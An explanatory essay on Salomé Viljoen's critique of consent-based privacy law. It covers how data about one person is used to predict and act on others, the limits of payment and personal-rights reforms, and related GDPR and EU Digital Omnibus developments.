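# Salomé Viljoen's critique of individual consent and control in privacy law

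## What is consent-based privacy law, and what was already thought wrong with it?

Salomé Viljoen is a legal scholar at the University of Michigan who studies the law of data about people. She argues that privacy law misses much of the harm of data collection, because companies collect data about one person largely to predict and influence other people who resemble that person. If she is right, neither the person's consent, nor a payment, nor stronger personal rights can settle whether the collection is acceptable.

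Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) makes her full case in about eighty pages of the Yale Law Journal. She presented an early version at a workshop in 2018. Phenomenal World published her short essay *Data as Property?* in October 2020, and *Democratic Data*, the draft that grew into the article, followed in November. She held fellowships in those years and is now an assistant professor. Her faculty profile (University of Michigan Law School, *Salomé Viljoen*) lists her recent themes as the socially beneficial uses of data, how public agencies might help govern it, and when it is wrong to turn social life into data. Her recent writing includes *The Right Understands That All Governance Is Data Governance*, a May 2025 essay on the federal government's databases, and the paper *Every Relevant Detail* (in University of Michigan Law School, *Content Posted in 2025*).

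In Viljoen's terms, the data subject is the person from whom data is collected, and the data collector is the company or agency that collects, analyses or uses it. Datafication means turning information about people into a commodity. Individual informational harm is harm that the collection or use of data does to the data subject, and social informational harm is harm it does to other people. An example of social informational harm is an insurer that learns from volunteers' shopping records which habits go with illness, and then charges more to customers who have those habits but didn't share their own records.

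Viljoen means the word "commodity" fairly literally. Companies can sell data, use it to improve their services, or use it to predict and change behaviour. The last of these brings in by far the most money, mainly through advertising, which supplied $134.81 billion of Google's $160.74 billion in revenue in 2019. When the streaming service HBO Max launched in 2020, it was unavailable for several months on Roku and Amazon Fire TV, which together had 63% of American viewing time, because the companies could not agree on who would control the user data and the advertising. All of them gave up a good deal of business as a result. These figures show how much firms value data, but not how well the data works, and Viljoen notes that inflated claims about what advertisers know are widespread in the industry.

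### How notice and consent works

Under the basic American rule, called notice and consent, a company may collect data about people if it tells them and they agree. In practice, the company writes terms of service and a privacy policy, and the user clicks to accept them. The law then presumes the terms are valid, and the contract governs what the company may do with the data.

The idea behind the rule comes from a 1973 federal report, *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, which examined how organisations were using computers to handle personal information. Its Fair Information Practice Principles became the model for many later privacy laws. As Viljoen describes them, the principles equate fair handling of data with individual control, so people should know how an organisation uses data about them, and the organisation should have their informed consent.

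These principles are guidelines, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, does not enforce them directly. Instead, it uses a general statute against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and holds companies to the promises in their own policies. State attorneys general do much the same under state law. A company that promises little therefore gives regulators few promises to enforce. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two privacy scholars whom Viljoen quotes, describe firms as "largely free to exploit data as long as they disclose their intentions".

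Congress and some states have added rights for particular kinds of data. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, people can dispute errors in their credit reports and have them corrected or deleted. HIPAA, the 1996 health-privacy law, lets patients see their records and requires hospitals to get written authorisation before disclosing them for most purposes beyond treatment, payment and the hospital's own operations. Other federal statutes cover children's data online, school records and financial information. California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 is broader. It lets residents ask what data a company collects about them and whether it sells any, and opt out of the sale.

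Nearly all of this depends on the data subject to read the notice, make the request or withhold consent. One exception is that the credit-reporting law also restricts who may use a credit report and for what purposes, whether or not the consumer acts. But newer bills mostly relied on the individual too. Between 2018 and 2020, members of Congress put forward nine comprehensive privacy proposals, and legislators in 28 states introduced 42 bills. Ari Waldman, who gives these counts in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend new work, observes that the new laws give individual consumers rights of access, correction, deletion and portability.

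Consent rules also restrain the government. In 1965 the Johnson administration proposed merging hundreds of federal databases into a National Data Bank. The public backlash eventually led to the Privacy Act of 1974, which, in Viljoen's summary, forbids agencies to share a person's records with one another without that person's prior written consent. Her 2025 essay describes how that rule came under strain as DOGE, the Trump administration's team for overhauling the bureaucracy, sought access to records across the government. She reports that privacy law was still keeping the team from full access to the Social Security systems, and she plainly wants it to keep doing so. So she can value a consent rule as a limit on government power while denying that consent determines whether collecting data is acceptable. But she also asks whether so much caution about government data has achieved anything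 beyond giving critics one more broken rule to protest about.

Viljoen calls this whole arrangement "data as individual medium". Lawyers working within it focus on what data reveals about the person who supplied it and let that person decide whether to consent. What the same data reveals about other people has little legal weight.

### The harms that privacy law recognises

Viljoen finds five sorts of harm in existing American privacy law:

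- Collection without consent. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the face-recognition company Clearview AI in 2020 for capturing more than three billion faceprints from online pictures without the knowledge of the people in them.
- Manipulated consent, which she calls "sludgy". A website might make "accept" a bright button and hide the refusal several menus down.
- Harms of access. These run in both directions: a person cannot see the file that a company keeps on them, or cannot stop others from seeing it. Someone whose harasser can look up personal details may stop speaking in public.
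- Reidentification. A hacker publishes a customer database, and a stalker finds an address in it. Many statutes try to prevent this by letting companies use data more freely once they have stripped out names and other identifiers.
- Inaccuracy and discrimination. A false entry in a credit report costs somebody a loan. For similar reasons, fourteen states bar private employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms, a policy known as "ban the box".

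In every case on the list, the person harmed is the person the data describes. The last example shows that this can leave out harm to other people. In a footnote, Viljoen cites research by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr suggesting that employers are more likely to discriminate against young Black applicants where such laws are in force. A rule about what one applicant must disclose seems to have changed how employers treat a whole group, including people with no conviction to hide.

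### Two older lines of criticism

Critics were objecting to notice and consent long before Viljoen's article, and many say that the consent is not real. People do not read privacy policies and would not have time to read them all. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor estimated in 2008 that an average user would need 76 days a year to read every policy they came across, at a national cost of $781 billion in lost time. The estimate is now dated, but the complaint does not depend on the exact figures. Reading the policies would not help much anyway, because the terms are take-it-or-leave-it.

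Companies that depend on data also have good reason to use "dark patterns", the critics' term for interfaces that steer people towards agreeing. Data does not wear out, and a company can copy it, combine it with other data and later use it in ways nobody had thought of when the user agreed. The Phenomenal World essay gives the example of people who tagged photographs of themselves and their friends in 2009 and could not have known that by 2018 companies working with the police would use such pictures for face recognition. The risk also grows as data from different sources accumulates, so a disclosure that was harmless by itself may become harmful.

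Most of these critics share an idea of what privacy is for, which Viljoen calls informational self-determination. She includes two views of privacy under that heading. Alan Westin defined privacy in 1967 as the claim of people to determine for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them, and many legal scholars have since defined it as some form of control. Ruth Gavison instead treated it as a condition that depends on how much access others have to a person. For anyone who starts from informational self-determination, the natural remedy is to make consent meaningful, with shorter policies, consent buttons that don't mislead and fresh permission for each new use.

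Another group of scholars rejected the idea that privacy is a private possession. On Viljoen's account, Priscilla Regan argued in 1995 that privacy matters to society because it protects the free association and free speech on which democratic politics depends. Regan also argued that markets make it hard for any one person to have privacy unless everyone is guaranteed a minimum level of it. Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, with social norms determining what is appropriate in each setting. A family doctor may properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist, but if the diagnosis reaches an employer, the norm is broken even if the patient signed a consent form. Julie Cohen started from the view that the self is shaped by society and constantly changing. She argued that privacy shelters the self from efforts to make it "fixed, transparent, and predictable",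 and that people without this shelter have less room for self-criticism and informed citizenship.

Others in this second camp had noticed before Viljoen that one person's transaction can hurt another. Omri Ben-Shahar, for example, wrote of "data pollution", comparing it to factory smoke that drifts over people who never dealt with the factory.

### Where Viljoen parts company with both

*Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen's brief restatement on the blog of the Law and Political Economy Project, argues that fixing every fault in the consent process would leave the main difficulty in place. Even under "gold standard consent", with a short policy, a consent button that doesn't mislead and every later use known in advance, people generally cannot consent on behalf of others. A person who sends a sample to a genetic-testing company also discloses facts about parents, siblings and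 cousins who never agreed. Viljoen holds that much the same happens between strangers who merely share a trait, through what she calls horizontal relations. Better consent would give the data subject a fairer deal with the data collector but would do little for these relatives and strangers.

Viljoen accepts the social-value theorists' view that privacy is a social good and builds on their work, but she says their arguments still ultimately locate the wrong in damage to an individual's ability to form a will and act on it. She thinks this is true both of the argument that everyone must have privacy because no individual can have it alone, and of the argument that democracy needs privacy because it needs citizens who know their own minds. That may be too tidy a reading of Regan, whose concern for free association looks like a concern for democratic politics in itself. Viljoen wants the law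 to count inequality as an informational harm "for its own sake", on an equal footing with the loss of autonomy. She points to surveillance technology that gives rich customers a smoother service and supplies the means to discipline and punish the poor. Under her approach, a critic would only have to show that data collection produces or deepens this unequal treatment, rather than that the system undermines somebody's self-determination, as the older view requires.

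Viljoen would therefore have a regulator ask whether making people's lives legible creates or worsens relations of oppression, exploitation or domination, rather than whether a company did it against their will or without paying them. Under this test, some data collection would be wrong even if every data subject freely agreed to it. The test could also permit, or even require, collection that some of them object to, if a fair welfare system depended on it. Readers who think of privacy as self-determination will probably find the second consequence much harder to accept than the first.

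Waldman, who reviewed the 2020 draft for Jotwell, calls the literature on privacy's social value "well worn" ground and does not count the description of privacy law as individualistic among the draft's main contributions. He considers the analysis of relations among data subjects new, along with the explanation of why those relations matter morally, and writes that it has already changed his understanding of privacy. His praise is weaker evidence than his sorting of old from new, because Jotwell exists to recommend work that its reviewers like and Viljoen thanks him in the published article. The sorting seems right, although writers such as Ben-Shahar had already described harm to outsiders. Viljoen made that harm central to the subject and tied it to inequality.

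Waldman also states Viljoen's conclusion more strongly than Viljoen does. In the Jotwell review, Waldman describes the core evil of the information economy as conscripting everyone into "a project of mass subordination". Viljoen writes that datafication is wrong "because (or when)" it gives rise to unjust social relations. The "when" implies that some data collection may not be wrong in this way, and somebody then has to decide which.

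## Why can one person's consent not settle what happens to others?

Viljoen's answer begins with what companies want the data for. She sets it out in the second part of *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, and the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Companies collect data largely to sort people into groups by the features they share, and then to predict or influence anyone in a group.
2. A company can therefore use one person's data to act on another person who shares a feature, even if the second person never dealt with the company.
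3. The second person has a stake in that data. The stake comes from what the company does with it, so it is the same whoever supplied it.
4. Consent rules take account of two parties, the data subject and the data collector.
5. The data subject cannot speak for the other people affected, who may want something different and never gave anyone authority to decide for them. Those people cannot protect themselves by withholding their own data either, because others like them will supply the same information.
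6. So even perfect consent leaves out most of the people with something at stake.

The argument depends mostly on steps 1 and 5. Step 1 is a claim about business. Viljoen accepts that companies still want data about a person partly to learn about that person, but she thinks large datasets and machine learning have made it profitable to learn about everybody else as well.

### Adam and Ben

Viljoen's main example starts from a real programme. In July 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI was testing tattoo-recognition software. The bureau had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to pictures of thousands of tattoos on prisoners and people under arrest, partly to identify tattoos that signal gang membership. Viljoen imagines a company, TattooView AI, that turns the pictures into a police tool. Officers photographed Adam's tattoo while he was in custody. Ben has the same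 tattoo, the tool matches it to a gang, and the police detain him.

The older criticisms of consent deal with this case well enough. Adam had no say when the officers took the picture, and he may object to what they did with it. If he had a firm right to keep his tattoo out of the database, he would probably use it, which would also stop the police from using his picture against Ben.

In the second version, TattooView gets its pictures by buying TattooID, a social platform where enthusiasts share their tattoos and look for designs. Adam, who regrets having belonged to a gang, willingly posts his pictures and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping they will help identify other members. The police detain Ben as before. This time nobody has coerced or misled Adam, and he approves of the result. A stronger right to refuse would not help Ben, because Adam does not want to refuse.

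Viljoen does not say whether Ben is in a gang. If he is, many people will think Adam did a public service. If he only has the tattoo, the police have detained a man based on a stranger's label. In both cases, Adam's consent cannot settle what is at stake for Ben, but the example doesn't establish that Ben's interest should win. That depends on which effects on other people are unjust, which requires a separate argument.

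Viljoen calls the link between Adam and TattooView a vertical relation. Data flows from Adam, the data subject, to TattooView, the data collector, on terms set by a contract and the background privacy law. The link between Adam and Ben is a horizontal relation, which exists because they share a feature that somebody else can act on. They have no contract and may never hear of each other.

Adam also stands for everybody who supplies tattoo pictures, and Ben for everybody on whom the police use the tool. These two populations can overlap, since a man who posts a picture may later be stopped because of other people's pictures. Ben has what Viljoen calls a population-level interest. It concerns what the whole first group supplies, regardless of whether the decisive picture came from Adam or somebody else. Any single interest of this kind may be weak, but each person has a great many of them,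 in data about many strangers.

On the Law and Political Economy blog, Viljoen puts herself in Adam's position. Google can classify her as a woman, a Millennial, a cat lover and someone who "lets her phone battery die", and use what it learns from her to profile other people in those groups.

### Friends and strangers

In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, people who installed an app gave a political consultancy access to their friends' data and helped it make inferences about strangers. By Viljoen's account, the consultancy collected data directly from about 270,000 people who downloaded the app, called "thisisyourdigitallife". Through them it also obtained the Facebook profiles of their friends and family, for a total of about 87 million profiles, or some 320 for each person who installed the app. It used this data to train a program that targeted political advertisements at some of Facebook's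 190 million American users, based on how likely they were to respond.

In the first stage, one person's permission gave access to another person's actual profile. Better consent rules can address that by requiring the friend's permission too, and Facebook suspended this sort of access in 2015 (Ben-Shahar 2018, *Data Pollution*). In the second stage, the firm applied patterns it had learned from some users to other people, who might have had no connection with anyone who installed the app. Asking the friends for permission would not have helped these people. The figures show how far the data reached, but they are not evidence that the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

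*Privacy Dependencies*, by Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, names these two cases. According to a review in Jotwell, the article calls a dependency tie-based when it arises from a social or other tie between people, and similarity-based when it arises from a likeness between them. Genetic testing is a tie-based case, and the review adds that police now routinely search uploaded genetic profiles to find distant relatives.

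Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call inference about strangers the "tyranny of the minority", meaning "a choice forced upon the majority by a consenting minority". When a few people disclose something about themselves, an analyst can find which easily observed traits go with it and draw the same conclusion about everyone else who has those traits. Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. Parsons and Viljoen (2024), in *Valuing Social Data*, explain that Target built its model from customers who had signed up for its baby registry and then applied the model to customers who had not.

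The Target case also shows a limit to step 5. Target learned a rule from the registry, but to apply it to other customers, it also needed to see what they were buying. It could not have applied the rule to a customer who paid in cash and left no record. Even when people can't stop others from teaching a company what a trait means, they can still protect themselves to some extent by hiding that trait, as Ben could by wearing long sleeves. That gets harder as more of daily life leaves a record. Parsons and Viljoen imagine a woman called Becca who has never used a pregnancy app, but who watches streaming services, wears a fitness tracker and shops online. Companies that know how these habits change among the app's users can infer that she is probably pregnant too.

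### What is a refusal worth?

Refusing consent usually achieves little, partly because one person has little bargaining power. One record adds almost nothing to a dataset of millions, so a company loses almost nothing when one person drops out and has no reason to offer that person better terms. The records are very valuable together, because more data generally improves predictions, so the company tries to collect from everyone.

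The second reason concerns protection, and Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, provide an economic model that puts numbers on it. Suppose a company wants to estimate some trait of two people, Ruth and Sam, such as how much each would pay for a holiday. Before it has any data, its uncertainty about each of them, measured as a variance, is 1. The correlation between their traits is 0.9. Each person's data shows that person's trait with some random noise added, also with a variance of 1, so the data has a variance of 2. The share of uncertainty that a record removes is the square of its covariance with the trait, divided by the variance of the record. For Ruth this gives:

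- 1² / 2 = 0.50 if only Ruth sells her data
- 0.9² / 2 = 0.405 if only Sam sells
- 2 / (4 − 0.9²) = 0.63 if both sell

Sam's data alone reveals about four-fifths as much about Ruth as her own would. Once he has sold, the company has already removed 0.405 units of uncertainty about her. Her own data would raise that to 0.63, so she protects only 0.22 by refusing. If she values her privacy at 1 per unit, she would want 0.50 as the only seller but will take 0.22 once Sam has sold. Sam will likewise take 0.22 if Ruth has sold, so the company can buy both records for 0.44, less than the 0.50 it would pay for one alone. In Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, two records cost less than one whenever the correlation is above about 0.85.

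Now suppose that Ruth and Sam both value their privacy at 2, twice what the information is worth to the company. A sale would then harm them more than it benefits the company, so ideally neither would sell. But if the company offers each of them 0.44, both will accept, and it will pay 0.89 in total for information worth 1.25 to it. Ruth gives up privacy that she values at 1.25, so even after the payment she is 0.81 worse off than if nobody had sold. She can't do better by refusing alone, because Sam's sale would still leave her 0.81 worse off. Both consented knowing the consequences, yet both would have been better off if the law had forbidden the sale or if they had agreed to refuse together.

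The result rests on several assumptions. The traits follow a normal distribution, and everyone knows how closely they are correlated. The company makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Every improvement in its estimate of a person's trait counts as a loss of privacy for that person, while the benefits of better prediction go to the company. At a price of 0.44, it would also be stable for both people to refuse, since neither would sell if the other refused. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company gets whichever of the two outcomes it prefers. In their model, the market still works efficiently if people who care a lot about privacy have traits unrelated to anyone else's. It also works efficiently if everyone values their privacy at less than the information is worth to the company, in which case the low price only shifts money from the sellers to the company.

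A correlation of 0.9 is also far too high for strangers. If the correlation between every pair of people is 0.3, then by the same formulas one stranger's record removes only 4.5 per cent of the uncertainty about Ruth. A hundred strangers' records remove 28 per cent, and a thousand remove 30. Adding more strangers' records would then make little difference, but Ruth's own record would still remove another 29 per cent. Her refusal therefore protects what is peculiar to her, but almost nothing of what she has in common with other people. Ben is in a worse position than Ruth because the police only want to know about what he has in common with others.

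### By-product or product?

Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, agrees with Viljoen that one person's consent cannot justify harm to others. He compares this harm to pollution and looks to environmental law for remedies, such as limits on what data companies may collect, a tax on collecting it, and liability for leaks. He would prefer that the people who hand over their data pay the tax. A Facebook user with 1,000 friends exposes more people than one with 100, so he thinks the first should pay more.

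Surveys find that people worry about data collection, yet they give their data away for very little. Ben-Shahar argues that they fear what data collection does to society and care much less about what it does to them. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, however, a person can care a great deal about privacy and still sell their data for little because others have already given most of that privacy away. If their model is right, the low price is poor evidence of indifference, and a tax on people who sell their data would fall partly on those already losing privacy because of others. The tax could still help them if it were high enough to stop the sales.

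Viljoen objects to the comparison with pollution. Factory owners would probably "magic away" their smoke if they could, but a data collector would want to keep horizontal relations, because what it learns about other people is a large part of what it is paying for. In a footnote she accepts that data collection produces externalities, the economists' term for costs or benefits that fall on outsiders to a deal. That seems right, because an externality doesn't have to be accidental. In the model above, the company earns money from what it learns about Ruth even if she sells nothing. Ben is an outsider on either account, so the disagreement is over how the collector will behave when someone tries to remove the effect on him.

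Parsons and Viljoen say the collector wants data for its "prediction value", which is its usefulness for inferring or predicting things about people and acting on the result. They contrast this with exchange value, the price something fetches on a market. In their example, the pregnancy app keeps its promise never to sell an individual's data. But it sells insights about its users as a group, which its clients use to make inferences about Becca. One client might send her free prenatal vitamins, while an employer might drop her from a list of candidates because she looks expensive to hire.

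Acemoglu and colleagues propose a remedy called "decorrelation", in which an intermediary would alter each seller's data to remove what it reveals about other people. A factory owner might well install a pollution filter if it were cheap enough, but decorrelation would have defeated the purpose of Target's pregnancy score, which was to find pregnant customers who had not joined the registry. A regulator who proposed decorrelation should expect companies like Target to fight or evade it.

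A collector will pay a tax and keep collecting data wherever the predictions earn more than the tax costs. Reducing the amount of data may not help outsiders much either. In the example of the strangers, the company knew nearly as much about Ruth with a hundred sellers as with a thousand. Real systems track many features at once and gain more from extra data, so a reduction would probably affect them more than this simple case suggests.

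Setting the tax rate is harder still, because the harm to Becca depends on who makes the inference and why, and the app may know neither when it collects the data. Parsons and Viljoen argue that prediction value varies between settings and can grow as companies combine datasets. Ben-Shahar himself concedes that it may be impossible to tell which practices will be harmful until the harm occurs, and that data also brings large benefits to people who never supplied any. He falls back on a small tax, which would at least make companies think about whether they need everything they collect.

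The pollution comparison does fit some cases. Strava, a fitness app, published a map of its users' workouts that revealed secret American military sites, and it had nothing to gain from revealing them. Companies don't profit when hackers steal their databases either. Taxes, filters and liability suit harms like these, which the collector would be glad to avoid. Viljoen's objection applies to Target and TattooView, where the company wants the inference about outsiders or its customer is buying it. The objection holds even if the inference is poor. Parsons and Viljoen acknowledge that research on the value of prediction is still thin, but a company can sell a bad match as easily as a good one, and the police can detain Ben because of it.

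In cases of this second kind, somebody has to decide which inferences a company may draw and what it may do with them. Ben-Shahar doubts that regulators can make good decisions about this in advance. Nobody knew that records of internet searches could help detect epidemics until researchers tried it, and a rule that confined data to its expected uses might have stopped them. Viljoen's account of what companies want from data gives regulators more reason to make these decisions, but it doesn't help them decide well.

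## Would payment or stronger personal rights protect the people affected?

Two kinds of reform would leave these decisions with data subjects but put them in a stronger position to make them. Propertarian reforms would give people ownership of data about themselves, or a wage for supplying it. Dignitarian reforms would treat the data as an extension of the person and protect it through rights that nobody can sell. Viljoen thinks either would improve on notice and consent but do little for Ben, whom the police detained because of a picture of another man's tattoo.

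### Paying people for their data

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier was among the first to argue that companies should pay for data as a kind of labour. The economist Glen Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner took up the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018). They call the present arrangement "technofeudalism" because users do the work and a few owners keep the proceeds. Andrew Yang made data ownership part of his presidential campaign and later founded the Data Dividend Project to press companies such as Facebook and Google to pay their users.

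Viljoen identifies three promised benefits of these proposals. Owners would control what happens to their data. Owners and companies would negotiate an efficient amount of data collection, where no further deal could benefit one side without making the other worse off. And more people would share in the profits of the digital economy. She gives little weight to the practical difficulty of paying everybody, since advertising exchanges already price and settle billions of tiny transactions.

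Her doubts about bargaining are more serious. A few large companies that know what the data is worth would be buying it from hundreds of millions of people who don't know one another. Workers in a dangerous factory can see what they have in common, but companies design data collection to be painless, which gives people less to organise around. The payments may also be small. If Google had shared its entire advertising revenue for 2019 among two billion users, each would have received about $67. Payment at market rates might not reduce inequality, because advertisers pay more to reach people with money to spend. And those who most needed the $67 would feel the most pressure to sell, so privacy would become even more of a privilege than it is now.

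Paying people for their data would give nothing to third parties harmed by its use, and a legal data market can make their position worse. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency, bought access to a database owned by the data broker Venntel, which tracked millions of phones through weather and game apps. ICE used it to find and arrest people it suspected of being in the country unlawfully. Under *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision, the agency might have needed a warrant to get such records directly from the phone or app companies. A constitutional challenge would be weaker because ICE bought them on the open market, as anyone could. Paying the app users would have made the trade look more legitimate without making anyone safer from arrest. Most of those users also faced very little risk themselves, since movement data is dangerous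 mainly to people whom immigration officers are looking for.

The case for ownership is stronger than the small payments suggest. Roberta Fischli, in *Data-owning democracy* (2022), defends data ownership as a way to empower citizens. The title recalls the philosopher John Rawls's "property-owning democracy", in which the state spreads productive assets widely from the start instead of relying on taxes to correct the results later. In this kind of political argument, ownership matters more for the power it brings than for the income. Owners could refuse to deal with a company they distrust, or form a union to bargain for all of them. A union could have bound Ruth and Sam, the two sellers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, to refuse together.

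A union of data subjects would do much to fix the bargaining problem, but it would bargain for its members, and part of what it sold would be knowledge about other people. A union of tattoo enthusiasts, for example, could charge the police's supplier more if its pictures made it easier to identify men like Ben. Ownership gives data subjects a share of the profit from using their data to act on other people, and therefore a reason to let that use continue.

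A defender could reply that Ben should have a share or a veto too. But he has each of his traits in common with a different group of strangers, and if all of them had a veto, nobody could collect any data. If they voted instead, the scheme would start to look like the collective institutions that Viljoen proposes.

### Rights that nobody can sell

The best-known dignitarian critic is Shoshana Zuboff, whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) compares companies that collect personal data to colonisers. In Viljoen's summary, Zuboff argues that they invade people's inner lives, turn what they find into data, and profit by predicting and modifying behaviour. This damages the inward experience from which people form what Zuboff calls "the will to will". On this view, making a person legible is wrong whatever the company later does with the data, so paying people would not remove the wrong.

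The European Union has the closest thing to a dignitarian legal system, and its charter makes data protection a fundamental right. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can find out what data a collector holds about them, correct it, have it deleted or take it elsewhere. They can also object to some uses, restrict others, and challenge certain automated decisions. These rights have exceptions, but people cannot sell them. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, according to Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026).

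Consent requirements in Europe have worked less well. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent banners on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8 per cent met minimal legal requirements. In their experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised the rate of consent by more than 20 percentage points. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos tested 560 sites and found 27 that recorded consent after the user had refused it. These audits are six years old, and better enforcement could fix most of the faults they found.

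*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), by Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, bears more directly on Viljoen's argument because it examines what happened when people did refuse tracking. It used records from a company that tracked visitors to online travel sites. After the GDPR took effect, the company could observe about 12.5 per cent fewer visitors, but it could follow the rest for longer. This is probably because many of those who opted out had previously protected their privacy by deleting their cookies, the small files that identify a browser, which made one person look like several short-lived visitors. Without these people, the records were cleaner and advertisers valued the remaining visitors more. The company's predictions did not become significantly worse.

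Refusal therefore protected the people who refused and, if anything, made everyone else easier to track. The study covers only one industry, though, and doesn't measure harm to outsiders or to the visitors who stayed, who had at least nominally agreed to be tracked.

Even if the banners worked perfectly, Adam's right would let him object to his picture being used against himself, but not against Ben. Viljoen calls this "arbitrary and nonsensical", because both men have the same interest in not being detained over the tattoo. That seems too strong, since in many countries a suspect may refuse to testify against himself but cannot stop a neighbour from testifying, and few people find this absurd. A dignitarian could say that Adam's right similarly protects him from being used to bring about his own punishment. This is a coherent reason for the right, but it does not help Ben.

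Viljoen also sees a dilemma in choosing between the two reforms. Someone who wants to share out the profits from data has to accept that companies will go on collecting it, which dignitarians object to. Dignitarians can't offer payment, because they think it wrong to sell knowledge of the inner self, so they don't address the complaint about unequal wealth. She observes in the Phenomenal World essay that human rights are compatible with a great deal of inequality.

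The dilemma is easier to escape than she suggests. A government could give people strong rights over their data and also tax technology companies, sharing the revenue equally regardless of who had supplied data, so that nobody would be selling theirs. This would partly address both complaints, but Ben would still have no say in how the police use the tattoo pictures.

### Duties that apply whatever people choose

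An obvious objection is that the GDPR does much more than ask for consent. Consent is one of six grounds on which a data collector may process personal data. The others are a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the collector or a third party. Whichever ground it uses, the collector must have a specific purpose, collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure, and assess risky projects before starting them.

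Viljoen concedes most of this in her footnotes. She writes that the lawful grounds provide a framework "beyond individual ordering", and that scholars disagree about whether the collectors' duties make up for the limits of individual rights. She adds that the GDPR does not prohibit the advertising business that drives much of the collection. She is less careful in her main text, where she warns that under a dignitarian regime people could withhold their data from a public programme, such as tracing COVID-19 infections, because they disagreed with it. The GDPR's public-task ground lets an authority with a suitable legal mandate collect data without consent, and the authority can override an objection if its reasons are compelling enough. Her warning applies to a pure system of personal rights, which the EU doesn't have.

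It is harder to decide whose interests a collector should consider when carrying out these duties. Nolan (2023), in *The Individual in EU Data Protection Law*, finds that the individual remains central to the GDPR, though the regulation is not "entirely individualistic". It applies only to personal data, meaning data about an identifiable person, and whether processing is lawful depends largely on how it affects that person's interests. Nolan thinks this can leave people out, and that it burdens individuals with defending themselves through separate complaints. The regulation is also poorly suited to data about several people at once.

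The wording of the regulation supports Nolan's view. Under the legitimate-interests ground, the collector weighs its own interests, or a third party's, against those of the data subject, so third parties appear in the test only as people who might benefit. The rule on risk assessments applies more broadly, to projects likely to endanger the rights of "natural persons", which could well include Ben. But the list of what the assessment must contain refers to risks to "data subjects". A determined regulator could use the broader phrase to help outsiders, but the regulation gives them no representative.

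Even when a court reads a data collector's duties strictly, the collector may end up relying on consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Facebook's owner, Meta, could not rely on legitimate interests to personalise advertising without its users' consent. Meta then offered Europeans a choice between agreeing to be tracked and paying a monthly fee. Neither option limited what Meta could infer about other people from the data of those who agreed.

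EU governments now want to make the legitimate-interests ground easier to use. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR to let companies expressly rely on this ground when they develop and run AI systems. The member states opposed the idea in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that they accepted a version of it on 21 October as part of their negotiating position, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against.

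According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the governments' text would let companies train AI on personal data without consent. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the data subjects, who could object. Sensitive data, such as health records, could appear in the training material only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's output.

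In *AI*, a statement published two days after the vote, the privacy campaign group noyb calls the text "digital expropriation" and says it would make nearly any use of data for AI lawful, including the use of data about people who were never customers. That overstates the change if the balancing test survives, as KIberblick says it does. But the company would do the initial weighing itself, and a person's objection would remove only their own records from a very large collection. The proposal relies less on consent, as Viljoen would, but it leaves the decision with the company collecting the data instead of an institution that represents the people affected.

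Another amendment may matter more to those people. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and the governments refused. But the governments' text also says that data with the names replaced by codes is not personal data when held by a company that can't identify anyone from it. Such a company could still learn which shopping habits go with pregnancy and sell that finding to a shop that knows its customers by name. The original data subjects' rights would not apply to the company while it was learning about everybody else.

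The governments also dropped a plan to let people refuse tracking once, in their browser settings. Websites would instead have to offer refusal in one click and wait four months before asking again. None of this was law in December 2026. The European Parliament had been expected to settle its own position in February 2027, but Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament's talks have paused because of a split in the largest party group.

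### When the third party is also a data subject

Viljoen's account of a third party with no rights fits American law better than European law. When a shop applies a pregnancy model to Becca's purchases, it is processing data about her, so she is a data subject under the GDPR even if she has never used a pregnancy app. She can ask what data the shop holds on her, and the shop has to stop using it for direct marketing if she objects. She also has some protection against important decisions that are fully automated. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that this protection can cover the calculation of a credit score if the lender relies heavily on the score.

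Such rights help most when the company keeps a record under the person's name and there is time to correct a mistake, as when a bank turns down a loan. They come too late for a man the police have already detained, and a job applicant who never hears back may not know there is anything to challenge. They also leave the model unchanged. Becca can have her own record deleted, but the shop can still apply what it learned from other people to the next customer.

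Anti-discrimination law has a different advantage. It covers how an employer or landlord treated somebody, wherever the information came from. An American employer covered by federal law may not reject Becca because it infers that she is pregnant, even if the app's users gave their data freely. But she would have to find out that this was the reason and prove it. The law also protects only certain traits, which don't include being labeled a gang member or having a particular pattern of movement, although either can stand in for race or national origin.

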